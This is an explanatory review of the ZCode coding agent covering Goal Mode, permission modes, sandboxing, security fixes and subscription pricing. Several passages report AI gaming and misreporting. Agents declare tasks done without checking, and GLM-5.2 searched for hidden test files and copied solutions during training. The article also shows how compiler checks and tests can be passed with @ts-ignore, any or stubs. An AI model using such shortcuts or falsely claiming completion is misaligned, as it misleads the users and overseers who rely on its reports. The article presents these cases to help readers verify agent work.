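With ordinary subagents, the main agent decides which ones to start as it works. That works for a handful of tasks but becomes unreliable for a long list, because the model may lose track of which tasks it has already assigned. Version 3.14.0, on September 19, added dynamic workflows, in which a single script directs several subagents. A user starts a workflow from a menu or by typing `/workflow`.

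Suppose a company wants to update 200 files to work with a new version of a software library. A script could start one subagent for each file, run ten at a time and then have another subagent review the results. The subagents still make the judgments about code, but the script is an ordinary program that keeps the list of files, so none are skipped. The agent seems to write the script itself, since Z.ai reported on September 22 that it had cut the tokens needed to submit and modify such scripts.

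The concurrency limit is the number of subagents that may run at once. A higher limit finishes the job sooner but uses up the quota faster. Since September 22, users have been able to change the limit while a workflow is running. Version 3.15.1, on October 12, added the option of a separate model for each subagent, so the user could give the 200 routine edits to a cheap model and the review to an expensive one. It also added settings that the user can adjust before creating a workflow, and saved runs for replay.

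A day after that release, Z.ai fixed requests that failed when agents ran in parallel or called models in quick succession. Since November 3, a workflow that stops because the user has run out of quota resumes when the quota resets. The December 1 version shows how many parallel tasks are at each stage and summarizes the failures, so a user with 200 subagents doesn't have to read every conversation.

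### Worktrees for parallel tasks

ZCode can work on several tasks in the same project at once, but two agents that edit the same folder can overwrite each other's changes. One agent's half-finished work may also make the other's tests fail. Git worktrees solve this. A worktree is an additional folder connected to the same repository, with its own branch and its own copy of the files, so one agent can repair the login page in one folder while another redesigns the menu in a different folder.

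ZCode added support for worktrees in version 3.18.2 on November 13 and extended it to projects on remote computers on December 1. Users manage worktrees in the settings. If both agents have changed the same lines, somebody still has to decide which version to keep when the branches are merged, so worktrees work best for tasks that touch different parts of a program.

### Skills, plugins and MCP

A skill is a text file with instructions that tell the agent how to do a particular job, such as preparing a company's release. Dragos found that ZCode looks for the user's own skills in `.claude/skills`, a folder name from Claude Code, so people who switch may not have to rewrite theirs. Users can call up a skill by typing $$ in the message box.

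A plugin is a package that can contain skills, specialized agents, commands, connections to outside services, and language servers, which help the agent navigate code. It can also contain hooks, which are actions that run automatically at certain points, such as formatting each file after an edit. ZCode also gives access to Claude Code's plugin marketplace. The catalog that Copes saw in September included browser automation, Android emulation, video tools and the production of Word and PDF documents. The release notes date a "plugin marketplace" to October 20, which must refer to a new version of the one Copes had used.

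Z.ai has steadily added to ZCode's plugins. Version 3.15.1, released in October, introduced plugins with their own visual interface, and on November 3 Z.ai released a plugin that publishes a website with a click. Since November 22, ZCode has included LibreOffice, Python and Poppler, so users don't have to install them separately for the document plugins to work. The next day's release removed an additional visual check from the plugins for documents, spreadsheets and presentations. This probably makes them faster, but it gives users more reason to check the results themselves.

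ZCode connects to outside tools and data through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that many agents support. An MCP server is a small program that lets the agent take certain actions, such as searching a company's database. Z.ai provides four of its own, for web search, reading web pages, summarizing repositories and understanding images. The image server helps models that accept only text, such as GLM-5.2, by having another model describe screenshots. Users once had to install Node before using MCP servers. Version 3.17.2, in November, removed that requirement and added a draft settings page for people who would rather not edit configuration files by hand.

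### Scheduled and idle-time tasks

ZCode can also start a task without a new message from the user. The user can schedule a task, with a time and a rule for repeating it, by filling in a form or describing it in the chat. Z.ai provides four templates: a digest of the project's changes every weekday, a daily scan for risks, a release summary on Fridays, and a check on Wednesdays that the documentation still matches the code. All four produce reports, which suits unattended work because a mistaken report does less damage than a mistaken edit.

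Idle-time tasks run when Z.ai has spare computing capacity rather than at a fixed time, and they don't use the subscriber's quota. They suit work that isn't urgent. Z.ai formally launched them on August 11, although Dragos still described them in November as "rolling out to subscribers". The September release notes mention a limit on runs. Automations only work while ZCode is open, but on Linux it can stay open in the system tray after the user closes the window.

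### Browser and computer control

According to Dragos, ZCode's built-in browser was a passive preview at the July launch. By November, a plugin that is on by default let the agent open pages, click, fill in forms, scroll and take screenshots. One of the plugin's two skills is for testing an interface by using it as a user would. An agent with these tools could open the Gomoku game, place five stones in a row and check whether the program declares a winner. With GLM-5.4, which interprets images, it could also check whether the board fits on the screen.

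Version 3.18.2 lets the user click on part of a page in the browser to show the agent what to change, and preview the page at different device sizes. On December 1, Z.ai added control of the user's own Chrome or Edge. This is useful for sites where the user is already logged in, but it also exposes those accounts to the agent's mistakes.

Computer control extends the same idea to other desktop programs, which may have no command for the agent to run. ZCode had this feature by September 21, when Z.ai fixed a bug that could prevent it from starting. Since November 3, it has supported separate cursors for multiple sessions.

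## How does Goal Mode decide that a long task is finished?

Coding agents often stop too early and still report success. The Gomoku agent, for example, marked a mobile layout as done without ever viewing it. In an ordinary task, the model alone decides when the work is done. Goal Mode adds a check before the task can end.

### Setting a goal

The user sets a goal by typing `/goal` and an objective. ZCode allows one goal per session and stores it in the session's state. MCP Directory calls it a "state machine", which here means a record that is always in one of a few conditions, such as active or paused. Compaction can shorten or drop an ordinary instruction, which is only a message in the conversation, but a goal that the harness stores separately should survive even a very long session.

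Dragos lists the commands:

| Command | Effect |
|---|---|
| `/goal` | Shows the current goal and its status |
| `/goal <objective>` | Sets a goal or replaces the existing one |
| `/goal replace <objective>` | Explicitly replaces the current goal |
| `/goal pause` | Stops further rounds but keeps the goal |
| `/goal resume` | Continues from where the user paused |
| `/goal clear` | Removes the goal |

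Pausing a goal preserves the completed rounds, the record of tool calls and the files. ZCode also restores the goal when the user reopens a closed session. If the user stops a running task, ZCode pauses the goal too, so that it doesn't keep using quota unattended. A panel shows the goal's status, the elapsed time, the number of rounds and the tokens used.

### The check after each round

In each round, the agent edits code and runs commands and tests. Yicai reported in August that ZCode then uses the files, command output and test results to judge whether the agent has met the goal. If it hasn't, another round starts without a message from the user.

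According to Dragos, Goal Mode doesn't accept a plan, a checklist or a long time spent working as proof that a goal is complete, and it won't mark the goal complete while any to-do item is unfinished. Z.ai calls the design "failed-closed", meaning a goal stays open until the check succeeds. The to-do rule is sensible, but it can only catch unfinished work that is on the list, which ZCode itself writes when it breaks the goal into tasks.

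One of the goals Dragos suggests is "Fix all TypeScript compile errors". TypeScript is a form of JavaScript in which programmers declare what kind of data each variable holds. Its compiler reports every place where the code contradicts those declarations. Suppose a project starts with 40 errors:

1. The agent finds that 30 errors come from one outdated definition of a customer record and corrects it. The new definition exposes four mismatches elsewhere, so the compiler now reports 14 errors. The check fails.
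2. The agent repairs all 14, and the compiler reports none. But the to-do list also includes running the project's tests, which the agent hasn't done, so the goal stays open.
3. Two tests fail because one of the repairs changed how the program calculates a discount. The agent corrects the repair and runs the compiler and the tests again. Both succeed, nothing is left on the list, and the goal is complete.

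Without the check, the agent could easily have stopped after the first round and reported that it had fixed the main cause.

This works because the compiler's result is clear. In *A deep dive into ZCode*, Copes gives "Make the app better" as an example of a bad goal. After one round the agent could point to changed files and passing tests, but no command can show that the app is now good enough. The check would have to pass almost any change or keep sending the agent back for more work. Nous Research, whose Hermes agent has its own `/goal` command, says the feature's most common failure is that the agent finishes too soon or carries on endlessly because the objective was too vague.

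Hermes lets the user write a goal as a "contract" with up to five parts: the outcome, the test that proves it, what must not change, which files and tools the agent may use, and when it should stop and ask. ZCode users can put the same information into an ordinary sentence. Another of Dragos's examples replaces "make it faster" with "Get this page's Lighthouse performance score above 90", a score measured by Google's web page auditing tool. This goal still needs a constraint, because the agent could raise the score by deleting a large photograph the owner wants to keep.

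### Who judges the work?

It isn't clear how independent ZCode's check is. MCP Directory calls it an "independent verification step" but doesn't say which model performs it. Dragos writes that the agent looks at the evidence, but doesn't mention a second model either. "Independent" may therefore mean only that the same GLM model reviews its own work in a separate step. Z.ai has published ZCode's code, so a programmer could find out by reading it.

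The identity of the judge matters because a model that has spent an hour on a repair still has its own explanations in its context window. If it decided in the second round that a failing test was irrelevant, it will probably repeat that decision when it judges the result. Requiring evidence still helps, because a model that has to point to the output of a test command can't rely on a general impression that the code looks right. But it is reasonable to treat the check as disciplined self-assessment until somebody shows that it is more than that.

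Some competitors clearly use a separate judge. In Qwen Code, Alibaba's coding agent for its Qwen models, an independent judge model decides after each round whether the agent has reached the goal. This is meant to avoid the bias of an agent "declaring itself done". The judge can also rule that a goal is impossible, for example because the agent lacks a necessary permission, and Qwen Code then gives up and explains why.

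Claude Code also has a separate judge, although Qwen presents having one as an improvement on Claude Code's version of the feature. After each turn, Claude Code sends the goal and the conversation to a small, fast model, by default Claude Haiku, according to Anthropic's *Keep Claude working toward a goal*. That model returns "met", "not yet met" or "impossible" with a short reason. If the result is "not yet met", the main model uses the reason as guidance for its next turn.

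A separate judge can still lack information. Claude Code's judge can't open files or run commands, so it has only the conversation to go on. It could detect missing output if Claude claimed that the tests had passed without running them, but it might have no evidence that Claude had run only half of the tests. ZCode's check may do better because it takes changed files into account, provided that it reads the files themselves and not just the agent's description of them.

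I would expect a good check to recognise impossible goals too.

A goal that depends on a password the agent doesn't have will never pass. Neither Dragos nor MCP Directory mentions an "impossible" verdict in ZCode, so the user may have to notice the problem and clear the goal.

Dragos recommends a small trial before any long run, with the goal of adding a `README.md` file that contains a project overview and verifying that it exists. The agent should confirm that the file is there and read it before declaring success. This trial shows whether a check takes place, but it shows little about how the check handles a difficult case.

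### What a passing test leaves open

Even an honest judge can make the wrong decision if the evidence is poor. The developer of goalkeeper, an add-on listed on Ecosyste.ms, points out that tests can pass on stubs, which are placeholders for code that nobody has written yet. A stub for a tax calculator might always return 20 because the only test expects 20. Once the tests pass, goalkeeper therefore has a new subagent, which hasn't seen the first agent's reasoning, review the changes.

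The TypeScript goal has similar loopholes. The comment `@ts-ignore` suppresses compiler errors on the next line, and the type `any` switches off most checking for a variable. An agent could reach zero errors by adding enough of both, and the compiler's output would look the same as if it had fixed the code.

Z.ai saw GLM-5.2 take shortcuts like this in training. According to The Decoder's *Zhipu AI's GLM-5.2 closes in on closed-source leaders in coding marathons*, the model downloaded solutions from GitHub and searched the file system for hidden evaluation files. It also chained commands together to find secret test cases and feed them into a script that produced the answers.

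Goal Mode shares some conditions with training, including a pass-or-fail check at the end and an agent that can run commands. The tests are usually in the same folder as the code, so the agent may not have to search for them. Unlike in training, the model's parameters don't change while it works for a user, so a successful trick in ZCode doesn't teach it to cheat, but it may have kept habits from training. Z.ai used a filter and a model judge to deal with the shortcuts during training, but the results don't show how often the released model takes them in ZCode.

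Users can make cheating harder by stating what the agent must not do. Anthropic suggests adding a condition such as "no other test file is modified". For the TypeScript goal, the user could also forbid new `@ts-ignore` comments and new uses of `any`. Someone still has to check the result. Dai (2026), in *How to Use ZCode with GLM-5.2*, advises reading the changes and running the project's tests again, whatever the agent reports. Tests the agent has never seen would be better still, because it can't have written code just to pass them.

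The longer Goal Mode works unsupervised, the harder it is to verify what it did. *The /goal Command and the Verification Problem* (Vaughan, 2026) warns of the same problem in Codex. Splitting a large migration into several goals gives the user less to review at a time and makes a mistake in the first part less likely to spread through the rest.

### Runs that go on too long

A check that sends unfinished work back to an agent can also keep it working without improving the result. More rounds help only if the model has something new to try. Z.ai says on its *GLM-5* page that earlier models, including GLM-5, tended to "exhaust their repertoire early" after some quick gains.

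ZCode 3.17.2 has a safeguard against repeated actions, but it is unclear from the release notes on Releasebot whether this covers Goal Mode. If it does, it should catch an agent that runs the same failing command all night, but not one that makes steady progress on the wrong solution. Dragos considers Goal Mode safe to leave running overnight because of this safeguard, which seems too generous. Claude Code has a comparable rule, which stops the loop when the agent has answered the judge for several turns without using a tool.

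Long runs can also use many tokens. MCP Directory reports that the 55-million-token task mentioned earlier took 27 percent of one user's weekly quota, but doesn't say whether it was a Goal Mode run. It also quotes a much happier user, who said ZCode "runs all day on goals without issues". These are two anecdotes, and the difference may be due to the tasks.

Codex can end a goal when the goal uses up its token budget. In Claude Code, the user can add a limit such as "or stop after 20 turns" to the condition. The published descriptions of ZCode's commands don't mention such a budget, so the token count in the goal panel is worth watching, especially in the first few rounds.

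People running goals on a remote computer also used to worry about dropped connections. In June, Dai advised them to check the state of the repository after any interruption rather than assume the task had resumed. Since October 20, remote sessions have kept running when the user's own computer disconnects.

### When Goal Mode arrived, and who had it first

Goal Mode existed before its official launch on August 11. Dai's guide, based on how the application behaved in June, describes ZCode's goals, and they appeared on the download page on July 1. Bitdoze's *Zcode Review* (2026), dated July 3, attributes the feature to version 3.2. The August announcement probably marked the end of an early-release period.

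Z.ai wasn't the first to offer such a command. OpenAI added `/goal` to the command-line version of Codex on April 30 and made it generally available on May 21, according to Vaughan. Anthropic added the command to Claude Code in mid-May, in version 2.1.139. MCP Directory was therefore wrong when it wrote in July that Claude Code had no direct equivalent, and Dragos's comparison table still had the same error in November.

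Before any of these commands existed, programmers were already using the "Ralph loop", a one-line script by Geoffrey Huntley that repeatedly gives an agent the same instructions. *Codex /goal and the loops Bob already ran* (Bob, 2026) describes Codex's command as OpenAI's version of that loop. At the end of a turn, Codex inserts either a prompt for continuing the work or one for when the budget limit is reached. OpenAI recommends goals that are "bigger than one prompt but smaller than an open-ended backlog", which is good advice for ZCode too.

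GLM Coding Plan subscribers who want a separate model to judge whether a task is finished can already use Claude Code. The configuration in *A deep dive into ZCode* uses GLM-5.3 for the main work and the smaller GLM-5.3-Flash for the jobs Claude Code normally gives to Haiku. Those jobs include judging goals, so GLM-5.3-Flash would judge whether GLM-5.3 had finished.

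## What can the agent do without asking permission?

How often the agent needs approval depends on the permission mode, which the user chooses below the message box or changes with Shift+Tab. A goal left running overnight can stall if the agent needs approval and nobody is there to give it.

### The four modes

*A deep dive into ZCode* describes the four modes Copes found in the selector at the start of September. They are probably still current.

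| Mode | Earlier names | Changing files | Running commands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask before changes | Always Ask; Confirm Before Changes | Asks first | Asks first |
| Edit automatically | Accept Edits; Auto Edit | Doesn't ask | Asks first |
| Plan mode | – | Waits until the user approves a plan | Waits until the user approves a plan |
| Full access | Bypass Permissions | Doesn't ask | Rarely asks |

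"Ask before changes" is the most cautious mode for ordinary work, but it still lets the agent read files. In Copes's test, the agent needed approval only to run a command in the terminal. ZCode also allows some read-only commands without approval, and Z.ai added more of these for the Windows command prompt on November 22, according to Releasebot. The mode therefore protects files from unwanted edits, but it doesn't necessarily stop the agent from reading a password left in the project.

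With "Edit automatically", the agent changes files without asking, and the user reviews the edits afterward. Commands still need approval, but this is a weaker safeguard than it looks because many commands run project code, which the agent can edit. If the agent has just rewritten the tests, a user who approves the familiar `npm test` also approves whatever the new tests do.

In Plan mode, the agent starts work once the user approves its plan. Dragos doesn't say whether each edit and command then needs its own approval.

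Full access removes most of the remaining permission prompts. Copes would use it only for disposable projects. Dragos likewise recommends it for low-risk tasks, but he also suggests combining Goal Mode with either Full access or automatic editing so that the agent can work without interruptions. For a project that matters, automatic editing with the test commands approved in advance is the better choice, even though an overnight run may still stop if the agent needs another command.

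Accounts of the number of modes differ. In the spring, Bitdoze listed four under older names. By July, both MCP Directory and Bitdoze's *Zcode AI Review* counted five. The extra one was "Default Mode", which MCP Directory describes only as having "balanced confirmations". It was missing from the selector Copes saw in September. Dragos still had it in his table in November, but his five modes match the July list, so he may not have updated that part of the review. Z.ai's October release notes mention an "Autonomous Mode", which appears in neither list and is most likely another name for Full access.

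It is also unclear which mode is the default. Z.ai's demonstration on *Simple, Fast, Vibe‑Ready* runs in "Ask before changes", so new users probably start in that mode. Nobody seems to have said so explicitly since "Default Mode" disappeared from the selector, so it is worth checking the setting before the first task.

### Approving a command

When the agent wants to run a command that needs approval, the harness holds the request and shows it to the user on a card. In his test, Copes had three choices:

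- **Allow it once.** The harness runs the command and gives the output to the model. It will ask again next time.
- **Allow the pattern for the project.** The harness runs the command and stops asking about similar ones in that project. Other projects keep their own permissions.
- **Deny it.** The command doesn't run, and the agent has to find another way or do without the result.

Allowing a pattern saves the most time, but the user needs to know how much it covers. A pattern that covered every command beginning with `git` would allow the harmless `git status` but also `git push`, which sends saved changes to a server where colleagues may receive them. Copes doesn't say how broad ZCode's patterns are.

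Since September 19, users have been able to grant full access from the same card, and since November 13 they have also been able to choose any permission mode there and have ZCode remember Full access, according to Releasebot. This is convenient but somewhat risky. People are most likely to grant full access when they are tired of being asked, and if they do it to get past one harmless command, they give up the chance to review the next one.

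Permission modes apply only to the agent's actions. The repository uploads discovered in September came from the application itself, and no permission setting controlled them.

### Does ZCode have a sandbox?

A permission mode controls whether the agent has to ask before an action, while a sandbox limits what the action can reach once it runs. Anthropic's *Permission modes* makes this distinction for Claude Code.

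Suppose the user approves a script that builds a program, and neither the user nor the agent notices that it contains harmful code. Without a sandbox, the script normally runs with the user's own rights, so it could read private files elsewhere on the computer and send them to a stranger. A sandbox that allowed access only to the project folder and one download server would block both actions, despite the user's approval.

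Claude Code and Codex both offer sandboxes. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* describes one for Claude Code in which the user chooses which folders and network addresses commands can reach. According to OpenAI, Codex works inside a sandbox by default and asks for permission when it needs to go outside it.

ZCode doesn't appear to have a general sandbox for the agent's shell commands. Z.ai's release notes from September 17 to December 1 mention a sandbox only for workflow scripts. Other restrictions cover single features, such as a rule that commands for adb, a tool that controls Android devices, may only use programs inside the project's workspace. The notes mostly record changes, so they could omit a sandbox that Z.ai had built earlier. But Copes and Dragos both explain the permission modes in some detail, and neither describes a sandbox. MCP Directory compares the modes to Codex's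 "sandbox tiers", which overstates the protection they provide, since asking for approval doesn't limit what an approved command can do.

Users can supply the missing barrier by running ZCode's work in a container (an isolated environment with its own files) or on a separate computer. ZCode supports remote projects, and Z.ai has fixed at least one bug that affected containers, so some people evidently use it this way. The agent could still damage anything the user shared with the container, and send data out unless the user also restricted its network access.

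AkiGarage's *ZCode-supervisor*, an independent add-on, puts a second agent, Codex, in charge of planning the task and listing the files that ZCode may edit. The add-on records the state of the project before ZCode starts and inspects the changes afterward. It rejects the result if ZCode has edited a file outside the list, if the tests fail or if a changed file contains something that looks like a password. By default, it prepares tasks with Full access only in disposable folders or isolated worktrees.

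These are sensible precautions, but the inspection happens after the work is done, when a bad edit can still be rejected but data that a command has sent elsewhere can't be retrieved. A worktree also doesn't prevent a command from reaching other files on the same computer.

### Control from a phone or chat app

Users can supervise the agent from a phone with ZCode's Remote feature, which mirrors the desktop application after they scan a code. The session still runs on the desktop, so the computer has to stay on. Copes likes the feature because long tasks often stop over a single question, and answering from a phone is better than finding the task blocked two hours later. Since Remote mirrors the application, users should be able to approve commands there too, although Copes doesn't describe doing so.

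The Bot Channel connects ZCode to a chat app. Z.ai's launch page lists WeChat, Feishu (a workplace app from ByteDance) and Telegram, while MCP Directory and Dragos mention only the first two. According to Copes, users can do the following from a chat:

- check on a task or start another one
- change to a different project
- switch models
- select a run mode

His list doesn't include approving individual commands, but the last item may matter more. If the available run modes include Full access, someone who controls the chat could remove most of the approvals on the desktop without touching the computer. The chat account would then need to be as secure as the computer.

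At first, users connected a phone for remote control by scanning a code. On October 20, Z.ai added account login for "more secure connections" and a page for managing connected devices. With a code alone, security depends on who can see the screen and how long the code stays valid. Z.ai's release notes don't include the validity period. Logging in ties the phone to a known account, but it may be optional, since Z.ai describes it as something remote control "supports".

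When instructions come through a chat app, ZCode seems to rely on the user's account with the chat service. Its Feishu connection uses an authorization that can expire, and in October Z.ai fixed a bug that left group tasks unresponsive when the authorization expired. None of the reviewers describes a separate ZCode password for sending instructions by chat.

Group chats make permissions harder to manage. Since October 12, several people have been able to work with the agent in a Feishu group. Z.ai doesn't say whether every member can start a task or change the permission mode, or only the computer's owner. A team should find this out before connecting a group to an important repository, particularly if the group includes contractors or clients.

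### How well the limits have held

Z.ai repaired or tightened ZCode's limits in at least six releases between October and December. Releasebot lists these changes, among others:

| Date | Version | What Z.ai changed |
|---|---|---|
| October 12 | 3.15.1 | Dangerous commands in "Autonomous Mode" began to need confirmation. The built-in browser stopped granting permissions to websites by default. |
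| October 20 | 3.16.2 | Z.ai fixed a fault that could expose local files on Windows, and another that could put sensitive information in connection logs. |
| November 3 | 3.17.2 | Z.ai fixed a fault that could let high-risk operations through in Plan mode. Subtasks began to follow the main session's permissions, and scripts in custom commands began to need confirmation. |
| November 13 | 3.18.2 | Z.ai fixed a fault that let workflow scripts escape their sandbox. |
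| November 22 | 3.19.1 | Z.ai tightened its checks on adb commands, hooks and plugin options. Recognizing an iOS project no longer ran code from that project. |
| December 1 | 4.1.2 | Opening a repository with certain Git settings no longer started outside programs. |

The October change to dangerous commands was overdue. ZCode had been on sale internationally for more than three months, and until the change at least one mode could apparently run such commands without asking. Claude Code has a similar safeguard and doesn't automatically approve certain actions in any mode. Z.ai doesn't define "dangerous" in its notes. Any such filter will have gaps, because a harmless-looking command can start a destructive script.

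The faults fixed on November 3 are more troubling because they undermined Plan mode, which people choose for safety, expecting to read a plan before anything happens. Z.ai's short description doesn't say whether the agent could carry out high-risk operations on its own or only with the user's approval, but either would be a surprise in a mode meant for planning. The subtask fault had a similar effect, since restricting the main agent is of limited use if the restriction doesn't apply to its helpers. Dragos concludes that Plan mode now works as a safety net. He may be right, but he relies on the release notes and doesn't report testing it.

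Z.ai fixed the sandbox fault about eight weeks after ZCode began offering scripted workflows. This matters because the release notes mention no sandbox other than the one for workflows. The fault also shows why a sandbox, though useful as a second barrier, can't guarantee protection.

Permission modes, even "Ask before changes", can't address the risk in the last two entries in the table. In both cases, ZCode could run something from a project while recognizing or opening it, before the agent had asked to do anything. Programmers would reasonably expect it to be safe to download a stranger's repository and look at the code.

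The release notes don't mention any exploitation of these faults or how Z.ai found them. The run of security fixes could mean that ZCode is badly built or that people are examining it more closely. Both seem plausible, because Z.ai was adding features very quickly and had published the code in September, which let outsiders inspect it. Either way, the record is a good reason not to rely on the permission modes alone to protect valuable files.

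It is also a reason to update promptly. Since version 3.18.2, ZCode has asked for confirmation before installing an update, so users who keep postponing an update go without its fixes.

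## What does ZCode cost to use, and is it cheaper than its rivals?

ZCode is free, so the cost depends on how the user pays for the model. The cheapest GLM Coding Plan is $18 a month, slightly less than the $20 plans for Claude Code and Cursor but more than GitHub Copilot's $10 plan. Z.ai's larger plans now cost more than twice what they did in the spring. The plans save the most money for heavy users who would otherwise pay Z.ai by the token.

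### Three ways to pay

GLM Coding Plan subscribers can use their allowance in ZCode, Claude Code and more than 20 other tools. When the allowance runs out, the agent stops until the next refill. Dragos, whose review contains referral links, reports that Z.ai never charges usage beyond the allowance to the user's account balance. Z.ai doesn't give refunds, so it makes sense to try one month before paying for a year.

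Users can also pay by the token through Z.ai's API, which lets programs call its models directly. GLM-5.2 costs $1.40 per million input tokens, $0.26 per million cached input tokens and $4.40 per million output tokens, according to *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost*. Z.ai has kept the same prices from GLM-5.1 through GLM-5.4. Its earlier price list, *Pricing*, gives $1.00 for input and $3.20 for output with GLM-5, and $0.60 and $2.20 with GLM-4.7. Z.ai's best model therefore costs about twice as much per token as GLM-4.7.

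Since October 16, Z.ai has managed subscription keys and pay-by-token keys separately. A subscriber who pastes a pay-by-token key into ZCode pays API prices while the plan's allowance goes unused. Dragos suggests checking after setup that ZCode's usage page shows plan credits.

The third option is a key from another provider. ZCode works with Anthropic, DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax and OpenRouter, among others, and with models on the user's own computer. The user pays the provider directly, and Z.ai gets nothing. This can be very cheap. MiniMax charges customers outside China $0.15 per million input tokens and $0.60 per million output tokens for M3.1 Flash, according to jia.je's *AI Coding Plan*, a list of Chinese subscriptions and prices. It can also be expensive. Although ZCode itself is free, a user who connects Anthropic with an API key pays Anthropic's usual token prices.

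Other companies sell access to GLM models, sometimes for less than Z.ai does. Doubleword, a hosting company, offers GLM-5.2 at $0.93 for input and $3.00 for output, or about half that for jobs that can wait. For GLM-5.4, ModelIndex.ai's *GLM 5.4 API Pricing & Speed* (2026) listed seven providers on December 3. The cheapest was PrimeIntellect, at $1.20 for input and $4.00 for output. It charged $0.10 for cached input, which matters more for an agent's costs than the other two prices.

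### The free trial

New users get up to 5 million tokens a day for five days, or up to 25 million in total. According to Dragos, the daily allowance is 3 million tokens for GLM-5.3 and 2 million for GLM-5-Turbo, a faster model for simple questions. The Decoder also reported 5 million a day at the July launch, when the main model was GLM-5.2.

The allowance ends with the trial. Three million tokens a day would cover more than 30 jobs the size of the Gomoku game, which is plenty for trying ZCode on small tasks. It isn't enough to test a very long run in Goal Mode, which can use tens of millions of tokens.

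### How the plan prices have changed

The Coding Plan became much more expensive during 2026. VibeCodeHQ's *Z Code Review 2026* (2026) found that the Lite tier cost $10 in March, when Claude Pro and Cursor Pro each cost $20. By the international launch in July, Lite cost $18 and the Coding Plan's Pro tier had more than doubled in price.

The table shows monthly list prices before discounts. The March prices come from VibeCodeHQ, the July ones from Z.ai's launch page (*Simple, Fast, Vibe‑Ready*), and the September ones from *A deep dive into ZCode*.

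| | March 2026 | July 2026 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lite | $10 | $18 | $18 |
| Pro | $30 | $72 for 5 times Lite's usage | $80 for 6 times |
| Max | $80 | $160 for 20 times Lite's usage | $168 for 14 times |
| Pro, per Lite-sized allowance | – | $14.40 | $13.33 |
| Max, per Lite-sized allowance | – | $8.00 | $12.00 |

Between July and September, the price of Max, the largest plan, rose by only $8, but its price per Lite-sized allowance rose by 50 percent. Max had a steep volume discount in July. By September, its subscribers paid only 10 percent less per Lite-sized allowance than Pro subscribers. Pro's price per allowance fell slightly, although the Lite allowance itself also changed between the two dates.

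Other published prices for the summer differ because of discounts. The launch page showed the plans at 10 percent off, which explains MCP Directory's starting price of about $16. *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost* gives a range of $12.60 to $112, which matches the yearly rates in HyScaler's *GLM's Coding Plan*. Those rates are 30 percent below the monthly list prices. Copes also found all three plans at 30 percent off in September, which would make them $12.60, $56 and $117.60. He doesn't say whether the discount required a longer subscription.

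Z.ai still advertised $18 as the starting price in October. Copes's September figures are the latest dollar prices for Pro and Max. Z.ai shows its current promotions at checkout, so that is the best place to confirm the price before subscribing.

The price rose more sharply for Chinese customers. Pro went from 149 yuan to 538 yuan a month, according to *Chinese AI firm opens online store to sell coding subscriptions* (Ma, 2026). At the exchange rate in that article, the new price is about $79, almost the same as abroad. In late November, jia.je listed Lite at 118 yuan and Max at 1,078 yuan.

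### How credits work

Until July 30, Z.ai measured the allowance in prompts. A Lite subscriber could send about 80 every five hours and 400 a week, and Z.ai estimated that each prompt would call the model 15 to 20 times. New subscribers now get credits, which are deducted according to the tokens they use, so a short question no longer counts the same as an hour of debugging. The *Plan Update Announcement* (2026) presents this token-based system as more transparent.

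For GLM-5.3, Z.ai calculates credits by multiplying new input tokens by 6.9, cached input tokens by 1.7 and output tokens by 24, then dividing the total by 10,000. A request with 100,000 cached tokens, 2,000 new ones and a 1,000-token reply uses 20.8 credits. More than 80 percent of those credits go to the cached tokens, which contain the conversation so far, so starting a new task when the subject changes can save a good deal of quota.

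Usage costs half as many credits outside peak hours, which run from 14:00 to 18:00 Singapore time, Monday to Friday. Programmers in Beijing, which is in the same time zone, pay the full rate during those afternoon hours. In New York, the peak runs from 1:00 to 5:00 a.m. in winter, so an American programmer who works ordinary hours always gets the lower rate.

Z.ai's plan page, *Overview*, lists these allowances. The token estimates assume that 95 percent of input comes from the cache, and they range from a week of use entirely at peak times to one entirely off-peak. The last column compares a month of full use with the cost of the same tokens through the API at September's list prices.

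| Plan | Credits per 5 hours | Credits per week | GLM-5.3 tokens per week | API value compared with the fee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lite | 2,000 | 10,000 | 48–97 million | 4–8 times |
| Pro | 12,000 | 60,000 | 290–580 million | 5–11 times |
| Max | 28,000 | 140,000 | 676–1,352 million | 6–12 times |

Z.ai advertises savings of "up to 92%" compared with its API prices, and the arithmetic supports this for a Max subscriber who uses the entire allowance off-peak. Few people will do that every week. Someone who uses a fifth of a Lite plan's allowance would probably pay about the same or less through the API.

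The credit system also appears much less generous than the old one. Z.ai valued the previous monthly allowance at about 15 to 30 times the subscription fee at API prices, compared with at most 12 times now. Both figures are estimates, and Z.ai doesn't explain how it calculated the older one, but the gap is too large to be explained by rounding. Subscribers whose plan Z.ai labels "Legacy Plan V2" can keep renewing it. Heavy users may be better off doing so, because the old plan ends as soon as they switch.

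In the summer, HyScaler quoted Z.ai as promising "tens of billions of tokens" a month for "roughly 1% of standard API costs". But by Z.ai's own valuation, the old allowance cost 3 to 7 percent of API prices. A Max subscriber working entirely off-peak could now get roughly 6 billion GLM-5.3 tokens a month.

The plan is a worse deal for GLM-5.3-Flash than for GLM-5.3. Flash uses a third as many credits but costs only about a tenth as much through the API, according to Copes. At peak times, a fully used $18 Lite plan covers only about $21 worth of Flash at API prices. Someone who mainly wants the small model could save money by paying by the token.

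### Resets and temporary bonuses

The five-hour allowance refills five hours after use, and the weekly allowance refills every seven days from the date of purchase. Z.ai sometimes gives subscribers reset cards, which refill one of the two allowances early. It has also refilled everyone's allowance at once, as it did in August.

Promotions make it hard to say what a plan is worth in any month. From September 3 to October 7, subscribers could use GLM-5.3-Flash in ZCode without limit between 23:00 and 09:00. For the last two weeks of that period, Z.ai also charged the off-peak rate all day. Both offers had ended by October 9, when jia.je reported no promotions running.

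The launch bonus officially ended in July, and by November Dragos could no longer find it in Z.ai's documentation. On November 23, Z.ai made a similar offer, raising the allowance for GLM-5.4 to 1.5 times the usual amount, according to Yicai's *智谱：GLM-5.4向GLM Coding Plan全量用户开放* (2026). Unlike the July bonus, which rewarded people for using ZCode, this one depends on the model. It applies to team plans and the two newer generations of individual plans.

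### What two jobs would cost

The Gomoku game used 89,000 tokens. At GLM-5.2's API prices, without caching, it would cost $0.12 if every token were input and $0.39 if every token were output. The actual cost is probably near the low end, since most of the tokens were likely input. If 10,000 of them were output, the game would cost about $0.15. At that price, a month of Lite costs as much as roughly 115 such games through the API, or nearly four a day.

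MCP Directory reports second-hand a user's complaint that a much larger task, of 55 million tokens, used 27 percent of their weekly quota. That implies a weekly allowance of about 204 million tokens. The five-hour limit was a fifth of the weekly one, so the task must have continued past at least one refill of the five-hour limit, unless the user had some kind of bonus.

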